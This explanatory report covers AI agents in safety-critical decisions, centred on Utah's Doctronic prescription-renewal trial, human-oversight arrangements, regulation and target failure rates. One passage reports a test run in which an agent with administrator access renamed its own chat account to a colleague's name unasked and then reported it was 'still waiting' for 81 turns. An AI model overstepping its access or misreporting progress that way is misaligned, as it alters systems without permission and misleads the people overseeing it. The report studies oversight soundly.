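# AI agents in safety-critical decisions: reliability, failure modes and human oversight

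## What AI agents and safety-critical decisions are, and how a person can take part

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on text that can also read records and write commands for other software. The tools are the functions that software offers, such as querying a database, running code or sending an order. A safety-critical decision is one where an error can cause death, injury or serious damage to property or the environment. Machines have made such decisions for decades in pacemakers, aircraft and nuclear power plants, and engineers have developed strict practices for designing these machines. Agents come from a different tradition, so anyone deciding whether to let an agent make safety-critical decisions needs some vocabulary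 from both.

### How an agent works

An agent has no settled definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They set four tests for inclusion instead of choosing among the rival definitions. The system must make consequential decisions with little oversight, break a high-level goal into parts (in practice, make at least three tool calls by itself), change something outside the conversation, and adapt to new tasks. The definition above leaves out the fourth test because an agent that only renewed prescriptions would be too narrow for the Index but could still hurt people.

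*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of what has happened and schedules checks. The two work in a loop, which *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) sets out step by step. The harness collects an observation from the environment and retrieves relevant notes from memory. The model uses both to propose an action. If the proposal passes a check against the rules for that tool, the harness executes the tool call. The result changes the environment and the memory, and the next step begins. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last.

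Suppose the goal is to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure medicine. The model might plan to start with the patient's record. If the record lists a recent kidney test, the model may next call a tool to open it; if not, it may ask the patient a question. Steps also differ greatly in their effects. Opening a test result changes nothing outside the agent, but if the agent sends an order to a pharmacy, the patient may have the medicine within an hour. Xu therefore separates read-only queries from irreversible operations, and recommends further checks or a person's confirmation for the irreversible ones.

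Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, while an agent can cause it directly. A person carrying out a chatbot's advice has a last chance to notice that it is wrong. With an agent, nobody has that chance unless someone designs a point for human review into the system. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, add that users also let the agent decide how to pursue the goal, and may never learn what it decided.

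Conventional control software also acts without waiting for anyone, but it follows rules, such as shutting a valve above a certain pressure, that an engineer specified in advance and can read, test and argue about. For much of what an AI agent does, no such rule exists until the model produces the next action. The AI company Anthropic similarly distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths set by a programmer, from agents, in which the model directs the process itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, instead distinguishes agents from fixed scripts by their closed loop, meaning that they revise their behaviour as their observations change. That criterion is less useful here because a thermostat has a closed loop too.

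This has practical consequences, some of which Wang and colleagues describe. When ordinary software loses a connection, it can resend the same request with the same identifying key, so the recipient can discard the duplicate. An agent's model writes the request again from scratch, so the second version may differ from the first and the duplicate check may miss it. Stored information can be intact but wrong, as when a summary changes "not checked" to "verified". Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point does not cancel an order that has already gone out, though older systems have this problem too.

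### The example: an agent that renews prescriptions

One example is an agent that handles repeat prescriptions. It reads the patient's record, checks for interactions with other medicines, looks at recent test results and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. It then sends the order to the pharmacy or passes the request to a clinician. The illustrative figures used here, which don't come from a real service, are 10,000 renewals a day, 20 steps per renewal, and a target of at most one seriously harmful renewal in 100,000. The agent would take 200,000 steps a day and, if it exactly met its target, would still issue a seriously harmful renewal every ten days on average.

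This agent is invented, but a real one resembles it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The system first verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the old label or bottle. It then checks Surescripts, a source of dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the system refers the case to a clinician. Otherwise, it asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new medical events and whether they have had the appropriate laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support renewal, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy. The system may only continue what a licensed clinician has already prescribed,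 for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, and only for 192 agreed medicines, none of which are controlled substances.

The risks depend heavily on the medicine and on which records the agent can access. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a dispensing record with a full medical record and lists what the dispensing record can miss. A dispensing record may not show declining kidney function, which matters for the diabetes drug metformin and some blood-pressure medicines, or a recent pregnancy, which matters for any drug that can damage a fetus. It may also show a medicine as active after a hospital has stopped it. The Office proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, and that flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, be removed from the list of drugs the system can renew.

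Refusing to renew a prescription can also harm patients, so refusal is not a safe default. The same memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The estimate covers every reason people miss their medicine, not only slow renewals, so it does not measure how many deaths a renewal agent could prevent.

### Fault, error and failure

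In everyday speech, people use "failure", "error" and "fault" almost interchangeably. Engineers who study dependable computing, or whether a system's service deserves people's trust, distinguish between them. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

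The prescription agent can supply an example of each:

- **Fault:** a tool reads dates in the wrong order, taking 10/01 for 1 October when the laboratory meant 10 January.
- **Error:** in mid-October, the agent's notes therefore list a nine-month-old kidney test as two weeks old.
- **Failure:** the agent renews the full dose for a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated since January.

A fault may not lead to an error, nor an error to a failure. On a test dated 5 May the fault stays dormant, because both readings give the same day. The error may also disappear before it does any damage, for instance if the agent opens a newer test before it decides. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the date-reading tool came from another supplier, the tool itself has failed, and its failure is a fault with respect to the agent.

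Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's purpose, which the written specification may describe badly. By their definition, an agent that follows its instructions exactly has still failed if it renews a drug that the instructions should have excluded.

The terms fault, error and failure apply even when no component is broken, as in a run that Wang and colleagues examined. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For 81 further turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. The fault was the choice to rename an account when the agent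 could have searched the directory. The error was the belief that Alex had received the question. The failure was that the server never started and an account was changed without anyone asking for it. The fault was a decision the model made during the run, not a defective line of code that someone could find and correct as in conventional software, and a second run might not reproduce it because a model's output can vary between attempts.

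### Why a reliable agent need not be safe

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A prescription-renewal agent that freezes halfway through a request has failed to do its job, but it has not released the wrong medicine. An agent that promptly completes every request, including the few it should have refused, finishes more tasks but may kill someone. This difference is why it matters whether a failure is dangerous, meaning it can lead to harm, or leaves the system stopped or otherwise safe.

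Wang and colleagues therefore want to measure the two properties separately. They distinguish completing the task, completing it without breaking any rule, and ending safely, which can include abstaining or handing the case to someone else. A single success rate counts both a cautious refusal and a lethal order as failures.

Stopping helps only if the system has a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without harm following. A train can usually brake to a halt, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its control system has to keep working. The prescription agent is between the two. It can hand a doubtful request to a clinician, but this protects the patient only for a limited time and only if someone responds. Handing over is close to a safe state if the patient has two weeks of tablets left and the clinician answers within a day or so. If the patient took the last tablet yesterday, or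 nobody reads the queue, stopping does not prevent harm.

### What the person does and what the machine keeps

Designers have long ranked the ways people and machines can divide work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank five roles that a user can play: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. If that is right, and it seems hard to dispute, good test results alone do not oblige anyone to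 give an agent more freedom.

In a safety-critical decision, much depends on whether the person acts before or after the agent's action takes effect. This distinction gives four basic arrangements, shown here for the prescription agent.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the machine keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides, with advice | Reads the agent's findings, makes the decision and sends the order | Gathering the information and choosing what to present |
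| The person approves each action (human in the loop) | Accepts or rejects each order before it leaves | The whole investigation and the proposed decision |
| The person watches and can intervene (human on the loop) | Follows the runs and stops one that looks wrong | The decision and the order, unless someone steps in quickly enough |
| The person reviews afterwards | Reads finished runs, either all of them or a sample | The decision, the order and whatever follows before the review |

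Even the first arrangement leaves the machine some influence, because a clinician who never sees the January date on a kidney test cannot question it. In the second, the person checks a judgment instead of forming one, and someone must decide which actions need approval. Most of the 20 steps assumed for each renewal only read information, so it would be natural to require approval only for the final order, but the reviewer would then be approving the result of an investigation they did not watch.

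An approval system also needs a way to decide when to ask. In the approver role that Feng and colleagues describe, the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and they acknowledge that an agent may have trouble reliably telling which actions are consequential. A harness that holds every order until a clinician releases it avoids this problem, because the agent doesn't decide which orders need approval.

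A person on the loop can help only between the first sign of trouble and the harm. At the extreme, Feng and colleagues describe an observer who can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise redirect the agent. Passi and Singh object that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Review afterwards comes too late to stop a patient taking the first wrong tablet, but it may stop them before the thirtieth, and it can expose a fault before it affects other patients. Researchers have to measure how many errors people actually catch in each of these positions.

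The labels are a poor guide to which arrangement a product has. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes two scales that use "consultant" for nearly opposite arrangements. On one, the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person invokes it, while on the other, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "human-out-of-the-loop" for its highest level of autonomy, but many writers apply "human in the loop" to any system with a person nearby. It is safer to check which of the system's actions can take effect before a person approves them.

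A deployment may also move from one arrangement to another. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. They review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterward, and then 5 to 10% of renewals each month. At every stage, a pharmacist can refer a renewal to a physician, and a patient can ask for a referral. At the volume assumed for the example agent, people would have to make 10,000 decisions a day to approve every renewal in advance. To check a 5 to 10% sample, they would have to read 500 to 1,000 renewals for each day of operation, many of them after the patient had begun taking the medicine.

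## Where agents are being considered for safety decisions, and what the rules require

Most machines that make safety-critical decisions today are not AI agents. A relay disconnects a damaged power line in a fraction of a second, and a driverless car brakes for a pedestrian, without a language model planning the response. The use of language-model agents is most advanced in medicine, where Utah began a trial of automatic prescription renewal in the winter of 2025–26. In power grids, nuclear plants and aircraft, language models mostly find and summarise information, and agents that would operate the equipment are still largely research projects.

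### Medicine and the Utah trial

Patients already rely on some machines that decide by themselves. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved an insulin pump that automatically adjusts part of the dose. In 2018 it authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. Each does one narrow task with one kind of measurement, whereas Doctronic's system draws on several kinds of information and covers about 190 medicines.

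Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce some state rules against Doctronic for 12 months from October 2025, provided the company followed an agreed procedure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiated the agreement. Patients kept their right to sue. Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, reports that the service started in December 2025 and costs $4 a renewal; other accounts put the launch in January.

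It is hard to tell from a prescription who made the decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. The agreement also protects that physician from state discipline for relying on the AI, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. A human is in the loop while doctors review each renewal, but once that review ends, the named physician is answerable for a prescription they may never have seen.

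The conditions for ending advance review have become stricter. Previously, it applied to the first 250 patients overall. The Office now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines, and must give its approval, before that group can move on. Prescriptions for a popular group, such as blood-pressure drugs, therefore no longer help a rarely used group qualify for automatic renewal. The Office also removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets, from the list.

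Seven months into the trial, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing its decisions. The article says 10% of cases would be checked in the second phase, but under the signed agreement, sampling starts only in the third. The first term ended in October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the Office.

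#### What the results measure

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Doctors judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

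For every 1,000 requests, that means about 720 recommended renewals, of which the first doctor accepted about 655 and questioned about 65. Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the questioned cases, and that at least one of the two doctors accepted 97% of all recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 that neither accepted. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had accepted.

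None of these percentages measures harm. A doctor who asks for a blood test has not found a dangerous prescription, and in analyses it gave the Office, Doctronic rated the disagreements reported in the early months as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But the doctors based their judgment on the information the AI had gathered. If that information omitted a patient's failing kidneys, the doctor and the AI could both wrongly approve the renewal. The 91% therefore shows how often a doctor would draw the same conclusion as the AI from the same information, but it is much weaker evidence that the information was complete.

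The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is sensible if the reviews are sound, and the state has commissioned an independent evaluation to check them.

About three months into the trial, the Office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incidents. A clinician had to authorise every prescription, so this is reassuring about the AI and doctors working together but is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

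Doctronic's best-known figure, a 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans, comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which also found that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. One founder, Adam Oskowitz, called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review, but neither the urgent-care study nor the first five months of renewals supports that claim.

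#### The objections

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial to be suspended immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. Its chair, Alan Smith, said in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) that members had learned of the trial from the news. Doctronic had promised, in the proposal that forms part of the agreement, to share performance results with the state medical board. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), to which the Office belongs, declined to suspend the trial because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill.

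That reply defends the first phase, but many critics were more worried about what would follow. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to any prescription renewal that a physician doesn't review at the time, partly because a refill request can reveal that a patient's condition is getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would become intermittent instead of continuous.

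The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responds that ordinary prescription renewals are often based on no better information. Clinicians may work through a queue of refill requests with little review of each one, and pharmacists in most US states can supply some continuing medicines based on the dispensing history alone. The comparison has some force, but the Office admits it has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and changes in test results matter most in long-term illness.

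The Office also argues that the trial's drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposes requiring blood results for three anti-clotting drugs and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. It recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their full medical record or accept a free remote consultation, but let them decline both.

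Liability was another weak point. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now bars companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance or insure themselves.

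Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, credits the trial with meaningful safeguards. But according to TechTarget, Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The concern is plausible, since Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could tune its system to approve more renewals because doctors had found many of its referrals too cautious. If it did, patients would be using a different version of the system from the one doctors had checked.

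#### Utah's other trials

Utah has approved further medical trials, some with numerical pass marks. Doctronic's signed agreement lists how often doctors and the AI agree as a measure but sets no minimum. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set one for Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes another minimum for Nolla Health, whose AI may also start treatment, and *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) gives the number of cases.

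| Trial | What the AI may prescribe | Doctors review before issue | Doctors then review afterwards | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 medicines | 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renewals, excluding controlled substances and antipsychotics | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
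| Nolla Health | New prescriptions and renewals of eight acne treatments applied to the skin | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, then at least 10% | At least 95%, with no missed referral of an unsuitable patient |

Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's first pass mark, although the two companies' agreements may count disagreements differently. Nolla has the lowest agreement threshold, but its second condition, on missed referrals, may be the most useful in the table. An agreement rate gives a minor disagreement about a cream the same weight as a dangerous prescription, so missed referrals are a much closer measure of the failure that matters.

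### Power grids, industrial plants and nuclear reactors

Grid operators must decide when to disconnect equipment and, in an emergency, whether to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the network running. Protective relays make many of the fastest decisions automatically. Control-room staff, who must be certified under North American reliability standards, make the slower ones. Language models are starting to be used mainly for paperwork. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that California's grid operator planned to test Genie, a generative AI product that analyses reports of equipment outages. A bad summary could mislead control-room staff, but they would still decide what to switch off.

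*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) proposes a control system in which one agent chooses an action, another checks it in a simulation, and a third asks for a new proposal if the check fails. No person approves the actions. The paper demonstrates the system on a small laboratory heating kit, which is much simpler than a chemical plant.

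In a nuclear plant, the protection system automatically shuts the reactor down when certain measurements pass set limits. Operators have authority over most other actions. The Diablo Canyon plant in California has introduced a generative AI tool for searching technical documents. The tool has no access to the reactor's controls.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

US aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over an aircraft's operation, but some automatic systems can take over. Garmin's Autoland, which is conventional automation and not a language-model agent, can choose an airport and land a small aircraft if the pilot stops responding. It made its first landing in a real emergency in Colorado in December 2025, after a loss of cabin pressure. It had engaged automatically, but the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave it on.

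In air traffic control, the decision is how to keep aircraft apart. *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, 2024) describes a language-model agent with tools for reading a simulated airspace and issuing instructions to aircraft. The best version resolved all but one of 120 imminent conflicts, with up to four aircraft at a time. Controllers remain responsible for separating real traffic.

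Driverless cars are already in commercial service, and they decide when to steer and brake. In *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, Brown (2026) says a car from Waymo, the largest US operator, can request help from remote staff at a confusing construction site. An employee might advise using the rightmost lane, which the car then does using its own sensors. Brown presents this as human oversight done well, but the employee is closer to an adviser than a driver, and no one working remotely could approve each braking decision in time.

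Brown cites Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona as a counterexample. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and formally had the authority to take over at any time. But the software repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian without alerting the driver, who was watching a video.

Most driverless cars use specialised software for perception and planning, so their record is weak evidence about general language-model agents. But the two fields are beginning to overlap. Waymo researchers have built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on Google's Gemini language model.

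### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

In a weapon system, the decision is which target to attack and whether to fire. Some older weapons can make this decision without a person, under narrow conditions. Once the crew switches a Phalanx naval gun to automatic mode, for example, it can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it before a person could react. AI that analyses intelligence can instead propose targets and leave the decision to an officer.

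That officer may have little time to use the authority. A Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, notes that such systems greatly increase the number of possible targets and can cut the time between finding and striking one from hours to minutes or even seconds. It also says the distinction between fully autonomous weapons and those under human control was one source of Anthropic's dispute with the US government in early 2026.

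The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows the department to develop autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often interpret the phrase about human judgment that way.

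The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Several categories are exempt, including some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships from sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department must follow the directive but can also rewrite it. "Appropriate" human judgment may mean a decision about a single shot in one case and a commander's earlier decision about where and when to activate the weapon in another.

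### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most general legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it requires providers, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
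- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article obliges the organisations that use these systems to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

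Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It does not generally require a human in the loop, so a person who monitors the system and can intervene may be enough. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring prior approval. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and a provider can warn staff about automation bias without knowing how often it affects their decisions.

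The stop button works better for a factory robot than for a prescription agent. A robot can usually freeze safely, but stopping a prescription agent is safe only if a clinician takes over the request in time.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, which include emergency patient triage and safety components of electricity, gas and water supply. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The 2028 date would probably apply to a prescription-renewal agent sold in Europe.

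Article 14 does not cover some of the most dangerous uses. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. For aircraft and cars, it leaves the detailed requirements to separate product laws, which EU legislators must align with the Act's principles when they update them.

### What the sector regulators require

**Medical devices.** US law exempts some software from FDA regulation if it advises a health professional who can independently review the reasons for its advice. The FDA revised its guidance on that exemption in January 2026. A system that sends a prescription to a pharmacy without a clinician's review does not seem to qualify for the exemption. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA told Politico in January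 that the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's agreements cannot waive federal law, so the FDA could still decide to intervene.

**Aviation.** The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems whose training ends before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation, which are much harder to certify. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous AI for later. Neither regulator has set out a general route for approving language-model agents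 to control an aircraft.

**Nuclear power.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, with narrow exceptions for trainees. This rule was not written with AI in mind, but it limits what an agent could do. In 2024, the Commission and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which recommends judging an AI system by the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. A document search tool would therefore need far less scrutiny than a system that adjusts a coolant valve. The paper creates no new legal duties.

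**Industrial control.** The clearest warning about language models comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Germany and several other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They recommend keeping a person responsible for those decisions and giving AI-enabled equipment a way to fail safely. Plant owners don't have to follow this guidance unless another rule or a contract requires it.

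Across these fields, regulators have mostly applied existing rules for devices, pilots and operators instead of writing new ones for agents. To help fill this gap, an international group of researchers (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including limiting an agent's access to what it needs, making sure it can be interrupted, and keeping it under human oversight. The principles have no legal force, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is much more mature for some than for others.

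### Government statements in 2026

Political leaders have called for more human control of AI than their laws require. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks. The compact has yet to be negotiated, so it places no duty on anyone who runs an agent today.

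Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account of the meeting called for AI to remain "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. None of these declarations is legally binding, and none specifies whether a person must approve an action beforehand or only be able to stop it.

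## Setting the failure rate that can be tolerated

Laws and official statements about AI rarely give a number for how often a system may fail, so whoever deploys a safety-critical agent has to set one. This target failure rate is the highest frequency of dangerous failures they will accept, per decision or per hour of operation. Engineers in aviation and the chemical industry have set such targets for decades, basing them on the harm a failure could cause rather than on how reliable the machine already is.

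### From a hazard to a number

Engineers begin by listing the hazards, meaning the ways the system could hurt someone. This can be manageable even when the system's internal workings are hard to follow. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers, gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft. The software may be complex, but its possible failures are a false alert, misleading information or no prediction. A prescription agent can likewise send an order it should have withheld, send the wrong order, or leave a patient without medicine.

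They then rate the severity of each hazard and decide how often they could tolerate it. The FAA lowers the permitted frequency about a hundredfold for each step up in severity. The limit for a "major" failure, which might injure passengers, is about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "hazardous" failure, which could kill a small number of people, it is about once in 10 million hours. For a "catastrophic" failure, which would cause multiple deaths and usually destroy the aircraft, it is about once in a billion hours.

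No calculation can show what people ought to tolerate. The main general standard for electronic safety systems is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. Its guidance on setting targets, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), lists factors to consider, including the law, regulators' advice and the views of the people exposed to the risk. The limit on risk is normally stricter for members of the public than for employees. The guidance also separates the risk to the most exposed person from the risk that one event kills many people.

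In the prescription example, one serious harm every ten days, at the assumed volume and target, means about 36 people harmed a year. The annual risk would be 1 in 25,000 for a patient who renews one medicine four times a year, and about 1 in 1,700 for a patient who renews five medicines every month. A limit stated per renewal does not show that the patients who take the most medicines bear the most risk.

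The next step is to divide the total among the hazards. A designer might divide one in 100,000, which is ten per million, as follows. These figures are also illustrative.

| Hazard | Serious harms allowed per million renewals |
|---|---|
| The medicine or dose is no longer safe for the patient, for example because of kidney disease | 4 |
| The medicine interacts dangerously with another one | 2 |
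| The order has the wrong drug, dose or patient | 2 |
| The patient goes without medicine because the agent refused, delayed or lost the request | 2 |

Each share then has to cover both the agent and its safeguards. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives a basic rule for a protective system that rarely has to act. Its tolerable probability of failure is the tolerable frequency of harm divided by the frequency of dangerous situations. The same arithmetic works for an agent that makes a fresh decision each time. Suppose that in 1% of renewals, the patient's kidneys have deteriorated so much that the usual dose is dangerous. That makes 10,000 dangerous requests per million, of which only four may end in serious harm. On the cautious assumption that every wrongly approved request causes serious harm, the agent and its safeguards together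 could miss at most one dangerous request in 2,500. If an automatic check of the latest kidney test caught nine in ten of the agent's mistakes, the agent itself could miss one in 250. This calculation fails if the agent and the check tend to miss the same patients, as they might when the test is absent from the record.

Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here. An agent that approved every request would be right about kidney function 99% of the time but would miss every patient in danger. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average can hide catastrophes that an agent causes 1% of the time.

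A target also needs a stated scope. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A target of "one serious harm in 100,000 renewals" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which medicines and patients it covers, what records the agent can read, and what counts as serious harm.

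### The IEC 61508 levels

IEC 61508 groups targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. A level applies to a particular safety function, such as closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. The unit for the target depends on how often the function must act (Intertek, *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety*, 2026). A home smoke alarm may wait years for a fire, so the useful figure is its probability of failing when needed. For functions that must act more than once a year, or continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour.

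| Level | Rare demands (at most one a year): average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Frequent demands or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
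| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without its shut-off valve, and the owner will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which falls within SIL 3.

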